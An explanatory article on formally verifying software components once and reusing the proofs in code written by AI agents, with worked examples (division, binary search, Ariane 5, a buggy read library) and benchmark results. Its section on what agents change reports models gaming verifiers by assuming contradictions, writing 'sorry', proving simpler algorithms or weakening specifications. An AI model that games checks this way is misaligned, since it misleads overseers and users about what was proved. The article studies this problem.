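# Verifying Software Components Once and Reusing Them in Code Written by AI Agents

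## Formal proofs about software and the idea of proving once

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise description of what it should do, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Most programmers have always relied on testing instead. They run the program on some inputs and ship it once the results match what they expected. A proof covers every input the description allows, including those nobody thought to try. But proofs have cost so much that for decades only a few critical pieces of software had them, mostly operating system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code.

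The effort of writing a proof about software is easier to justify if people have to do it only once. Much software consists of components, pieces with a defined interface that other programs can call, such as a sorting routine or an encryption function. One proof about a component could in principle serve every program that calls it. This matters more now that AI agents (language models that write, run and revise code with little supervision) produce code faster than people can read it and can also write proofs.

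### One small function

Here is a program that divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

The program repeatedly subtracts y from x until less than y remains, and counts the subtractions. At the end, q is the quotient and r is the remainder. A tester might try x = 17 and y = 5, get q = 3 and r = 2, and confirm that 5 × 3 + 2 = 17. That checks one pair of inputs, but if x and y are 64-bit numbers, there are 2^128 pairs. That number has 39 digits, and is too many for any computer to test.

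The example comes from Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which also introduced the usual way of writing down what there is to prove. A Hoare triple has the form {P} code {Q}. P is the precondition, which the caller must ensure before the call, and Q is the postcondition, which the component then guarantees after it. (Hoare himself put the braces around the code; later authors moved them.) For the division program a suitable triple is

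{x ≥ 0 and y > 0} divide {x = y × q + r and 0 ≤ r < y}

The two conditions together are a specification: a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the component must do.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a relation that holds before the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is x = y × q + r. At the start r equals x and q is 0, so the relation is x = y × 0 + x. Each pass lowers r by y and raises q by 1, and y × (q + 1) + (r − y) equals y × q + r. The subtraction happens only when y ≤ r, so r never drops below zero. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, which means r < y. Together, these facts establish the whole postcondition for 17 and 5 and for every other pair that satisfies the precondition.

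Hoare's version had no condition on y. With y = 0 the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever, yet the triple still holds, because a triple in his system covers only the runs that finish. A user who relied on the proof could therefore still hang the program by dividing by zero. Adding the condition y > 0 guarantees that the loop stops, because every pass makes r smaller and r cannot go below zero.

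Suppose another program converts m minutes into hours and minutes by calling the function with x = m and y = 60. A proof of that program must show that m ≥ 0 and 60 > 0. It can then use m = 60 × q + r and r < 60 as known facts, without examining the loop. Hoare already saw in 1969 that the proof of a subroutine could serve as a lemma, a ready-made step, in the proof of any program that calls it. He added that a programmer can always replace the subroutine with another that meets the same conditions. Repeated subtraction is a slow way to divide, and switching to a faster algorithm would not change the proof of the minutes program.

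### Proof assistants and SMT-based verifiers

Hoare's formal proof of this five-line program took twelve lines and two lemmas, and he called it "excessively tedious". Proofs about real programs need software to do the tedious part. Two families of tools do this, and they give later users rather different things to recheck.

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an agent builds the proof step by step. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in Rocq. The statement to prove is called the goal. The user enters a tactic, a command such as "split this into cases", and the assistant replaces the goal with new subgoals, or with none if the tactic proved the goal. When no subgoals remain, the assistant has a proof term, a complete record of the argument. The kernel, a small core program, then checks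 that term. At worst, a faulty tactic produces a term that the kernel rejects. The user keeps the proof script, the exact sequence of tactics, and anyone with a compatible version of the assistant and its libraries can replay it.

SMT-based verifiers require less work from the programmer. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that automatically determines whether formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be true. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants next to the code, and the verifier turns the annotated code into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and sends them to the solver. Dafny is a programming language with such a verifier built in, and Verus is a similar verifier for Rust. For the division program, a Dafny user would write down the invariant and leave the algebra to the solver. When the solver gets stuck, as Dafny's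 *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) concedes, users have to add assertions and other hints, and most developers have never learned the logic this takes.

The labour a proof takes differs greatly between tools. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the same 77 textbook algorithms to implement and prove correct in three tools. Gemini-3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The models date from early 2026, so the scores are out of date, but nearly every model in the comparison did best in Dafny.

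An SMT-based verifier normally leaves only the annotated source, not a finished proof that can be replayed, so rechecking means running the solver again and relying on it to succeed. Whether it does depends on factors unrelated to logic, such as solver settings, resource limits, and how obligations are grouped into queries. The experiments in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) ran under fixed solver settings, with caps on memory and on the time for each obligation. The agent first worked on its proofs in isolation, with one query per assertion, and then had to tune them together until they also passed in Dafny's default mode, where several obligations share a query.

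Proofs can also break after small edits that don't change what the code means. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) describes this problem and identifies irrelevant facts in the solver's context as one cause. New versions of the tool can cause failures too. *ExVerus* (2026) reports a rerun of an older proof-writing system, which had a success rate of 75.3% with the August 2024 release of Verus and 52.7% with the July 2025 release. Part of the drop came from prompts that fitted the old error messages, but the newer Verus is also stricter and rejects some proofs that the older one accepted.

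### Finding a proof and checking it

Tu and colleagues built an agent, AutoRocq, that writes proofs in Rocq. One goal it had to prove came from a short benchmark program and amounted to showing that a variable must equal 10. The agent tried 59 tactics, 48 of which failed, and completed the proof after 156.7 seconds. Replaying the finished script does not repeat the failed tactics.

Finding a proof takes more work than checking one because each goal allows many possible steps, and a valid step may still lead to a harder goal. To check a finished proof, the kernel only has to compare each step with a fixed set of rules. The gap is narrower with an SMT-based verifier, since the solver repeats its search at every recheck, but the invariants and hints are already in the file, so nobody has to work them out again.

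Ordinary mathematical proofs take a lot of work to check. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, and experts spent months verifying it, according to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude then wrote a 13-million-line version in Lean in 11 days, largely on its own. Nobody has to read it, because Lean's kernel checks it. A person who wants to know what Claude proved needs to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

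Because proofs are harder to find than to check, it makes sense for one party to produce a proof and many others to use it. A proof is a file, so it is easy to copy. A recipient who distrusts the author can run the checker without understanding the argument or repeating the search. Delivering programs together with such proofs is called proof-carrying code, an idea decades older than current AI agents.

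### What the first proof used to cost

The usual example of how much work such a proof takes is seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Its developers proved in Isabelle that the C code behaves as its specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original proof ran to 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 of the lines of C. It did not cover the assembly code or the code that starts the machine.

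Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Published totals differ because authors count different things. Tu and colleagues give 22 person-years, while Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 for design, documentation, code and proof together. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the code before work on the C proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144.

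Only 11 of the 20 person-years went into seL4 itself. The other 9 went into a formal framework for the programming languages, proof tools, and libraries of general lemmas, all of which other projects could use. A second, similar kernel would still have needed a new proof, but the team estimated in 2009 that proving it by the same method would take 6 person-years.

Six person-years is a lot of work for a few thousand lines of code, and CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about as much. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. With that much effort required, a proof made sense only for code that many people would run for many years with few changes.

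### What agents change

Agents add to the amount of code that needs checking. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that machine checking becomes necessary once people cannot review everything AI writes. Theorem is a verification company, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the premise is hard to dispute.

AI agents also reduce the work needed to produce proofs. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found to its author's surprise that it could complete many complex proof steps, though it still needed a human "project manager". In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million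 Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Comparing line counts overstates what the agent achieved, because the security properties are a narrower claim than the full specification of seL4. Even so, experts no longer have to spend years on this kind of work.

An agent's proof is also harder to trust than one from the seL4 team, who wanted a correct kernel and had reputations to lose. An agent that has to get a program past a verifier may find a way to do so without proving what the task asked for. Zhao and colleagues saw models assume a contradiction, from which anything follows, or write "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. Others proved a simpler algorithm than the one in the task. In Dafny, the verifier accepted 55.8% of Gemini-3 Flash's solutions, but only 40.3% were left after a second model screened out such cases.

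A checker that flags "sorry" still cannot determine whether the statement was worth proving. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement when it should be looking for the bug. In the division program, an agent could add the precondition y > x, so that the loop never runs, the quotient is always 0, and the proof is trivial. The triple is true and the kernel accepts it, but the function is useless for turning minutes into hours. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification firm Runtime Verification, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part moves to the specification and to the model of the code that the proof is about.

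### What can carry over

Suppose the division function has an accurate specification and a finished proof, and an agent working on an unrelated program finds it in a library. Ideally the library holds a certificate, which is a machine-checkable proof together with the exact code, specification and environment assumptions it applies to. Environment assumptions are what the proof assumes about the machine, the operating system, the inputs and the surrounding code.

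Hoare illustrated this with a toy computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Depending on how its designers treat overflow, 3 + 1 may halt the program, give 3, or give 0. The division proof holds for all three designs because it uses only laws of arithmetic that they share. A program that relies on 3 + 1 giving 0 is correct on only one of them. Hoare advised listing that rule among the program's preconditions. Its owner can then move the program and its proof to any machine that follows the rule, and can see in advance where the program will fail on the others.

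The agent using the library faces a more complicated version of the same problem. Its program may pass in a zero. An unverified compiler may rewrite the loop before the program runs. Its users may want to divide −7 by 2, which the precondition rules out. In each case, the code and proof file are copied perfectly, and the checker still accepts the proof. Rechecking the proof is quick, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the proof covers the new use. To settle that, one has to know what can carry over from one use to the next and what somebody has to establish again.

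## When an old proof still covers a new use

A certificate establishes one claim: this exact code meets this specification on any machine that fits these environment assumptions. An agent that calls the component from a new program needs a different claim, about its own inputs and its own purpose. The old proof supports that claim if five conditions hold:

1. The new program runs the same code, or code that somebody has proved equivalent.
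2. The new caller establishes the precondition before every call.
3. The environment assumptions hold wherever the new program runs.
4. The proved postcondition implies what the caller needs.
5. The trusted base still stands. This is everything that must be right for the proved statement to hold of the running program, such as the proof checker and the compiler.

Confirming that the code is unchanged is usually the easiest check, because a script can compare the two files. Checking the precondition, the environment and the caller's needs requires knowledge of the new program that the author of the proof did not have.

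### The rule of consequence

The conditions on the precondition and postcondition come from a rule in Hoare's system, the rule of consequence. Let {P} c {Q} be the proved triple for a component c. Let P′ be what the caller knows just before the call, and Q′ what it needs afterwards. Then:

If {P} c {Q} holds, P′ implies P, and Q implies Q′, then {P′} c {Q′} holds.

To see why, suppose a run of c starts with P′ true. Then P is also true, so by the old proof, Q is true if the run finishes. Q implies Q′, the condition the caller needs. This argument doesn't depend on how c works, so nobody has to revisit the old proof.

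In the minutes program, P′ is x = m, m ≥ 0 and y = 60, which implies the division function's precondition. Q′ is m = 60 × q + r with r below 60. Q′ follows from the function's postcondition because the function never assigns to x or y, so they still equal m and 60 at the end.

The old proof covers a new use when P′, the condition that holds before the new call, implies the precondition P, and the postcondition guarantees everything the caller needs. Dividing −7 by 2 fails the first requirement because the proof, though still correct, doesn't cover negative numbers. The loop stops immediately because 2 ≤ −7 is false, and the function returns a quotient of 0 and a remainder of −7.

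The postcondition can be too weak for a new use even when the inputs satisfy the precondition. Suppose a caller divides 10^18 by 1 and needs the answer within a second. The proof guarantees that the loop stops with the right answer, but at a billion passes a second, that takes about 32 years. The postcondition doesn't limit the running time, so it doesn't imply what this caller needs.

The rule takes the triple {P} c {Q} as a premise, and that triple is about the specific code c. Suppose a programmer replaces the loop with the processor's division instruction. The triple also holds for the new code if, from every starting state that satisfies P, the new code finishes with a result that the old code could also have produced. The two versions may behave differently from other starting states. For example, P excludes y = 0, where the loop runs forever and the instruction may raise an error.

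The triple's proof also relies on the environment assumptions. If one of them is false on the new machine, the triple may still be true there, but the proof doesn't establish it. Hoare advised listing the overflow rule among the preconditions, which amounts to replacing {P} c {Q} with {P and E} c {Q}, where E is the assumption. The caller must then establish E like any other part of the precondition.

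### Binary search on a very long array

Binary search looks for a value, the key, in a sorted array. It compares the key with the middle element and discards the half that cannot contain it:

```
low := 0
high := n − 1
while low ≤ high:
    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:       low := mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  high := mid − 1
    else:                  return mid
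return "not found"
```

The precondition is that the n elements of a are in ascending order. The postcondition is that the result is a position where the key occurs, or "not found" if the key does not occur.

The loop invariant is that every element before position low is smaller than the key, every element after position high is larger, low is at least 0, and high is at most n − 1. At the start, no elements lie before low or after high. On each pass low ≤ high, and the average of two numbers lies between them, so mid is a valid position. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, so is everything before it, because the array is in order. Setting low to mid + 1 therefore preserves the invariant. The same reasoning applies when a[mid] is larger than the key. Each pass removes at least one position, so the loop must stop. If it stops without finding the key, low is greater than high, so every position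 lies before low or after high, and the key is not in the array.

That proof is complete for whole numbers of any size. Jon Bentley proved a version of the program correct in his book *Programming Pearls* and tested it too. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that this version contained a bug. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

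The bug is in the midpoint. A signed 32-bit integer can hold nothing above 2,147,483,647. In Java, a larger sum wraps around to a negative number, 2^32 below the true value. Here is a search through 1.5 billion elements for a key in the upper half of the array:

| Pass | low | high | True sum | Stored sum | mid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,499,999,999 | 1,499,999,999 | 1,499,999,999 | 749,999,999 |
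| 2 | 750,000,000 | 1,499,999,999 | 2,249,999,999 | −2,044,967,297 | −1,022,483,648 |

On the second pass, the program tries to read element −1,022,483,648. Java stops with an error, and in C the result is unpredictable. Bloch put the threshold at 2^30 elements (about a billion), though the sum still just fits at exactly that length.

The caller used the function as specified. The array was sorted, and the caller wanted a position or "not found". The environment assumption that adding two integers gives their sum was false, and the proof relies on it to show that mid lies between low and high.

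*A survey of binary search* notes that programmers have argued over whether to blame the algorithm or the integer type. Either description fits, since one can also write the assumption as a precondition, n ≤ 2^30, which the caller with 1.5 billion elements has then broken. The precondition is better because a caller can check an array's length before a call, but is unlikely to search a proof for the steps that rely on unlimited integers.

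One repair is to compute mid as low + (high − low) / 2. With unlimited integers, this formula always agrees with the original, so the old proof still applies. With 32-bit integers, the second pass now gives 750,000,000 + 374,999,999 = 1,124,999,999, and no intermediate value exceeds high. Bloch's first repair for C also had an environment problem, because it added two signed numbers that might overflow, and the C standard leaves the result undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

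Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that programmers must also test it. But this bug would have been hard to find by testing, because triggering it takes an array of more than four gigabytes. Attempting a proof about 32-bit arithmetic exposes the bug without an array, because the proof has to show that low + high never exceeds 2,147,483,647, and the invariant doesn't imply that. Tests are more useful for checking assumptions that nobody thought to include in the model.

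### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. It had an engineering analysis and a good flight record, but no formal proof. The Ariane 5 project relied on that analysis and record much as a later user relies on a certificate.

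One routine converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was the "horizontal bias", which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Engineers had identified seven variables that could make such a conversion fail, but they protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that those were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

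On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias stayed within its limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. At 36.7 seconds the horizontal bias became too large, the conversion failed, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran identical software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

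The routine aligned the sensors before lift-off and had no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that crews could restart a late countdown quickly, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that the software would match Ariane 4's.

In terms of the five conditions, the code was the same but the precondition failed. The horizontal bias had to fit in 16 bits, and engineers expected it to fit because of an assumption about the flight path. The specified response to an error was also wrong for the new use. Any exception had to shut the processor down, which makes sense for a random hardware fault when a healthy backup is ready. Here both units had the same design error, and the rocket needed each to keep sending its best estimate. The supplier had followed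 its specification, which did not guarantee what the flight required.

The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure. The project had dropped the real units from its full-flight simulations, partly because it considered them already qualified.

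### Would a contract have exposed the fault?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the Ariane 5 crash a "reuse specification error". They argued that the conversion routine's code should have included an explicit precondition that the horizontal bias not exceed some maximum. Testers could then have switched on automatic checking of it. More importantly, a quality team would have compared every call with the precondition and seen that Ariane 5 violated it. They thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash.

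They also wrote that the original analysis had been right for Ariane 4, and that engineers who have proved a condition impossible need not check for it. "Proved" overstates what the engineers did, since the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. Leaving them unprotected was sound for Ariane 4, but the justification was not in the source code, and the volume of documents hid it from outside reviewers.

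Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, pointed out that the proposed precondition would not have worked because it applied to a number that was already an integer, but the failure came during the conversion to an integer. The precondition also had no lower limit, so it would have accepted −40,000, which does not fit in 16 bits. Garlington doubted that developers would have written a condition to guard against an event they considered improbable. Reviewers at the supplier would also have lacked the flight profile they needed to check the condition, and a full system test would have caught the fault without any contract. Jézéquel replied that the original paper was much less ambitious than this criticism supposed.

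The missing flight profile is the most serious of these objections. A contract supplies P, but checking that P′ implies P also requires knowing P′, which in this case depended on the new trajectory. A formal proof of the whole system would at least have stopped here, because nothing in the unit's specification limited the horizontal bias on Ariane 5. Someone would have had to supply a limit, and might well have used Ariane 4's.

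### Rules for reusable components in aircraft and cars

Regulators have faced the same problem with software supported mostly by test results and reviews. *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one way to carry approval evidence from one aircraft project to the next. It is voluntary, and the FAA still lists it as active. It refers to DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard for airborne software. The current edition is DO-178C, from 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*.

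Under the circular, the developer goes through the standard's objectives one by one, claims full, partial or no credit for each, and lists the assumptions behind the claim. One such assumption might be that the compiler and its options stay the same. An integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, gets no credit for an objective if it breaks the assumptions. The work divides roughly as follows:

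| | The supplier hands over | The integrator rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Requirements, design, source code and executable code, with versions | Whether the code and compiler match the supplier's assumptions |
| Interface | Required inputs, settings and resources, and limits on use | How data and control pass between the component and the rest of the system |
| Time and memory | The component's requirements | Actual use on the target computer |
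| Tests | Test cases, procedures and results | Integration and robustness on the target computer |
| Known problems | Open problem reports and their possible effects | Whether they matter in this system, and what has gone wrong in service |

After the FAA certifies the first product containing the component, it writes an acceptance letter. Later projects can reuse the component without another FAA review of its data if the component is unchanged, its use stays within the letter's limits, and no new safety or performance concern comes up. The letter typically includes a reminder that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

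The developer must also keep a list of everyone who uses the component and share reports of problems in service. A proof file in a public library comes with no such list or reporting by default. When Bloch found the binary search bug, he could only publish a blog post urging anyone with similar code to fix it.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a component that a supplier develops before knowing which vehicle will contain it. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that contains guidelines, has a chapter on these elements that includes a software example. The guidelines explain the standard without adding requirements. ISO put a draft of the next edition to a ballot in October 2026.

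The supplier works from assumptions about the future vehicle, and the integrator has to establish that they hold. If they do not, the integrator must begin an impact analysis, according to *Certify the Uncertified* (2022). That paper considers the approach for Jailhouse, a program that keeps several operating systems apart on one computer and was not written for cars. It concludes that certification would still be far from complete.

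Components with adjustable settings need extra care because they can behave differently under each combination. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) takes the standard to mean that the supplier should verify every possible configuration or argue that this is unnecessary.

The supplier records its conditions in a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, defines this manual as a description of the constraints and required activities for integrating or using the element. The chip maker Microchip, for example, requires integrators to fulfil every assumption of use in its manual. A certificate for verified software needs an equivalent list that an agent can check against the new program.

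### A checklist for one component in one new setting

Suppose a library holds a certificate for the repaired binary search, written in Java for arrays of 32-bit integers. An agent wants to use it in a program that finds the first log entry made at or after a given time. It would have to work through these questions:

1. Is the code the same? The agent compares its copy with the one in the certificate. If the log stores times as 64-bit numbers, the agent has to change the array type, and the changed code needs its own proof or a proof that the old argument still applies.
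2. Does every call meet the precondition? Logs merged from two servers may be out of order. The agent can sort them first, or prove that the merging step keeps them in order.
3. Do the environment assumptions hold? The proof may assume that nothing else writes to the array during the search. A server that rewrites old entries while the search is running breaks this assumption, even if the array was in order at the moment of the call.
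4. Does the postcondition give the caller what it needs? If five entries have the same time, the search may return any of them, but the program needs the first. If no entry has the exact time, the program needs the next one. Java's version encodes that position in its "not found" result, but the agent may rely on this only if the postcondition includes it.
5. Does the trusted base still stand? The agent reruns the proof checker and looks for reported faults in the checker, the compiler and the Java runtime.
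6. Does the whole program work on real data? The agent runs it on actual logs, including the longest ones it can get. Wrong results here may come from an assumption that nobody wrote down, in which case it belongs in the certificate before the next user arrives.

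## Writing a specification that will serve later users

The log program in the checklist needs the first entry at or after a given time, which the certificate's postcondition does not promise. A stronger postcondition would serve that program and other callers too. Let the function return a position i between 0 and n such that

- every element before position i is smaller than the key, and
- every element from position i onwards is at least as large as the key.

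The log program can use i directly, and i = n means all entries are too early. A caller looking for an exact match checks whether a[i] equals the key. If it does, i is the first occurrence; otherwise the key is not in the array. A third caller can read i as the number of elements smaller than the key. The rule of consequence lets one proof cover all these uses.

The loop in the earlier example stops as soon as it finds any match, so to meet the stronger postcondition, somebody has to rewrite it to keep searching to the left and then prove the new version. That work happens once, whereas the weaker postcondition leaves extra work for every later caller.

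A specification meant for reuse also has to cover every program that follows the component's rules of use. For a single function, these rules are the precondition. Many libraries keep data between calls, so their rules also concern the order of the calls.

### A library that fails on the second read

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give an example with three functions. `open` takes a block of data and returns a handle, an object that records the length of the data (the capacity) and how far the caller has read (the position). `read` copies some of the data into the caller's buffer and moves the position forward. `close` frees the handle. Simplified, `read` works like this:

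```
read(h, buffer, len):
    if h.position ≥ h.capacity:  return 0
    if len > h.capacity:         len := h.capacity
    copy len bytes, starting at h.position, into buffer
    h.position := h.position + len
    return len
```

The second `if` is wrong. It should limit len to the number of bytes that remain, which is capacity − position.

The specification in this example is a harness, a small program that makes a fixed sequence of calls to the library. It opens a handle, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the handle. The theorem is that the harness never crashes, whatever the data. Developers write such harnesses for fuzzing, which means running a program on random data to look for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem used them as the specifications in OSS-Verify, their project on 123 libraries.

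The theorem is true because the position is 0 at the first read, so the capacity equals the number of remaining bytes and the faulty limit happens to be correct. With n bytes of data, the function copies 64 bytes or n, whichever is smaller. The proof covers every input up to 64 megabytes.

Now suppose a caller has 64 bytes of data and reads them in pieces of 40:

| Call | Position before | Bytes left | Bytes requested | Bytes copied | Position after |
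|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 0 | 64 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Second read | 40 | 24 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

On the second call, position 40 is below 64, so the function does not return early. The request for 40 bytes is also below 64, so the function does not shorten it. It copies 40 bytes, the last 16 from beyond the end of the data. The program may crash or pass on whatever was stored there.

The caller used the function correctly, because programs normally call functions like this one repeatedly until they return 0. More fuzzing with the old harness would not find the bug, because the harness never reads twice, whatever the input.

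### A harness for every legal caller

Lim and colleagues propose a harness that takes its input two bytes at a time. The first byte selects which function to call (open, read or close), and the second supplies an argument such as a length. A proof about all inputs then covers every sequence of calls that the harness can produce.

The harness tracks whether a handle is open and skips a read or close if none is. Without this check, calling the functions in a random order could make the program read from a handle it never opened. The program might then crash because of that misuse, which would make the theorem false even for a correct library.

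The ordering rules are formulas in linear-time temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The rule for reading is

(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open))

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". G means "at every step", and X means "at the next step". "a W b" means that a holds until b happens, or forever if b never happens. So the formula forbids reading before the first open, and between a close and the next open. A second formula forbids opening a handle while another is open, or closing one that is not open. The sequence open, read, read, close satisfies both formulas, so the harness has to allow it. Anyone who tries to prove the theorem will therefore get stuck at the second read.

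Other rules concern values. For example, a caller must not request more bytes than its buffer holds. The harness does not restrict the content of the data, because the library itself must reject malformed data.

AI agents extracted these rules from the library's code and documentation and wrote the harness, and Lim and colleagues reviewed the results by hand. Even so, their example harness does not allow everything that the rules do. It computes the length of each read modulo 64, so it never requests exactly 64 bytes, which the original harness does. It also takes the length of the data from a single byte, which limits it to 255. A proof about this harness would cover many more callers than one about the original, but not all of them.

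The proof would also be harder. With the old harness, a prover can follow three calls from a fresh start. The new one contains a loop with no fixed number of calls, and each call depends on the state left by earlier calls. The prover therefore needs an invariant that holds in every state a legal caller can reach. In the example, the invariant is position ≤ capacity. The corrected `read` ensures that len ≤ capacity − position, so position + len ≤ capacity and the invariant still holds. The faulty version breaks it on the second read, when the position reaches 80.

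Real libraries need invariants about linked structures in memory and about which part of the program owns each buffer. OSS-Verify's proofs are about compiled machine code, where such structures are hard to recognise. But the extra work helps reuse, because once somebody has proved that each function preserves the invariant, that result holds for any legal sequence of calls.

Lim and colleagues built harnesses for 29 of the 32 projects with public OSS-Verify proofs. They left out one project that is not a library, as well as OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which each have more than 2,000 functions and would need harnesses too long to review. On average, the new harnesses call 89.3% of a library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the old ones. For the JSON parser cJSON, the share rose from 6.5% to 100%. These figures don't measure how many call orders a harness covers, so one that reaches 100% may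 still call the functions in only one order.

None of the 29 harnesses has a proof yet. Lim and colleagues released them as open challenges and report that ordinary fuzzing with them has already found new bugs.

### Too weak, too strong and too narrow

A harness that reads only once is too narrow: what it covers is correct, but it leaves out legal callers. Specifications can also be too weak or too strong. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate these faults with a binary search that must return the first position of the key, or −1 if the key is missing:

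| Fault | Example | The first proof | Later users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The postcondition accepts any position that holds the key, so for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] it accepts 3 as well as 1 | Succeeds | Cannot rely on getting the first position |
| Too strong | The postcondition does not allow −1 | Fails, because no program can find a missing key | Have no proof to reuse |
| Too narrow | The precondition forbids repeated elements | Succeeds | Need a new proof if their arrays contain repeats |

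In a fourth example, the precondition checks only the array's length, so it allows the unsorted array [3, 2, 3]. This makes the specification as a whole too strong, because it requires binary search to work on unsorted arrays.

People usually discover that a specification is too strong when the proof fails. An agent could then make the proof succeed by adding a precondition that the key is present, much like y > x in the division program, but that makes the specification too narrow. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, gives agents the better option of submitting a machine-checked proof that no implementation satisfies a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other even though each is satisfiable alone.

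A specification can be provable and still be too strong. For example, a specification that promised the exact number of comparisons in a search might be true of today's code, but it would prevent anyone from switching to a faster algorithm later.

### How well models write specifications

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on programming problems from the competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces. For each problem, a model had to write a specification, Rust code or a Verus proof, or all three from the description alone. GPT-5.5 scored highest on specifications and on the complete task. The benchmark came out in May 2026 with 946 problems, and a later revision has 1,006. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the original scores.

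| GPT-5.5, one attempt per problem | May 2026 | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Code from the description | 92.18% | 97.51% |
| Specification from the description | 48.31% | 57.16% |
| Proof, given the specification and code | 13.95% | 13.82% |
| All three from the description | 5.29% | 6.76% |

The proof scores are out of date. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5, given repeated attempts and feedback, had proved all 1,325 theorems from the benchmark's problems in Lean. But they used the benchmark's own specifications, so their result does not update the score for writing specifications.

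Newer models have done better on other benchmarks. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for specifications in Lean. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on the first attempt for 57.7% of the paper's 300 test problems, and within four attempts for 81.3%. On Verina, an older set of 189 problems, it succeeded on the first attempt for 77.8%. A much smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained for this task had higher first-attempt scores, 65.7% on the paper's own problems and 84.5% on Verina.

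Results from single attempts probably understate how well an agent can write specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a correct specification for 22.56% of the VeriContest problems in one attempt. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, it could run the verifier on sample tests and revise its draft, and it succeeded on 77.8% of 581 problems. The problems and grading also differed, so feedback from the verifier explains only part of the gap, though probably a large part.

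Competition problems are also easier to specify than most libraries because their descriptions state which inputs are allowed and what the answer must be. A library's rules of use are usually scattered across its code and documentation, and some may be known only to its developers.

### What "verified" can leave out

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification score combines three different things:

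1. whether the verifier accepts the program,
2. whether the statement it proved mentions the specification at all, and
3. whether the specification matches what the user wanted.

For the first two, they rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code for translation into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 simple problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. On two other sets of problems that share was 2.7% and 2.3%. Dafny still proves some properties of a program without a postcondition, such as that it terminates, but not that it gives the right answer.

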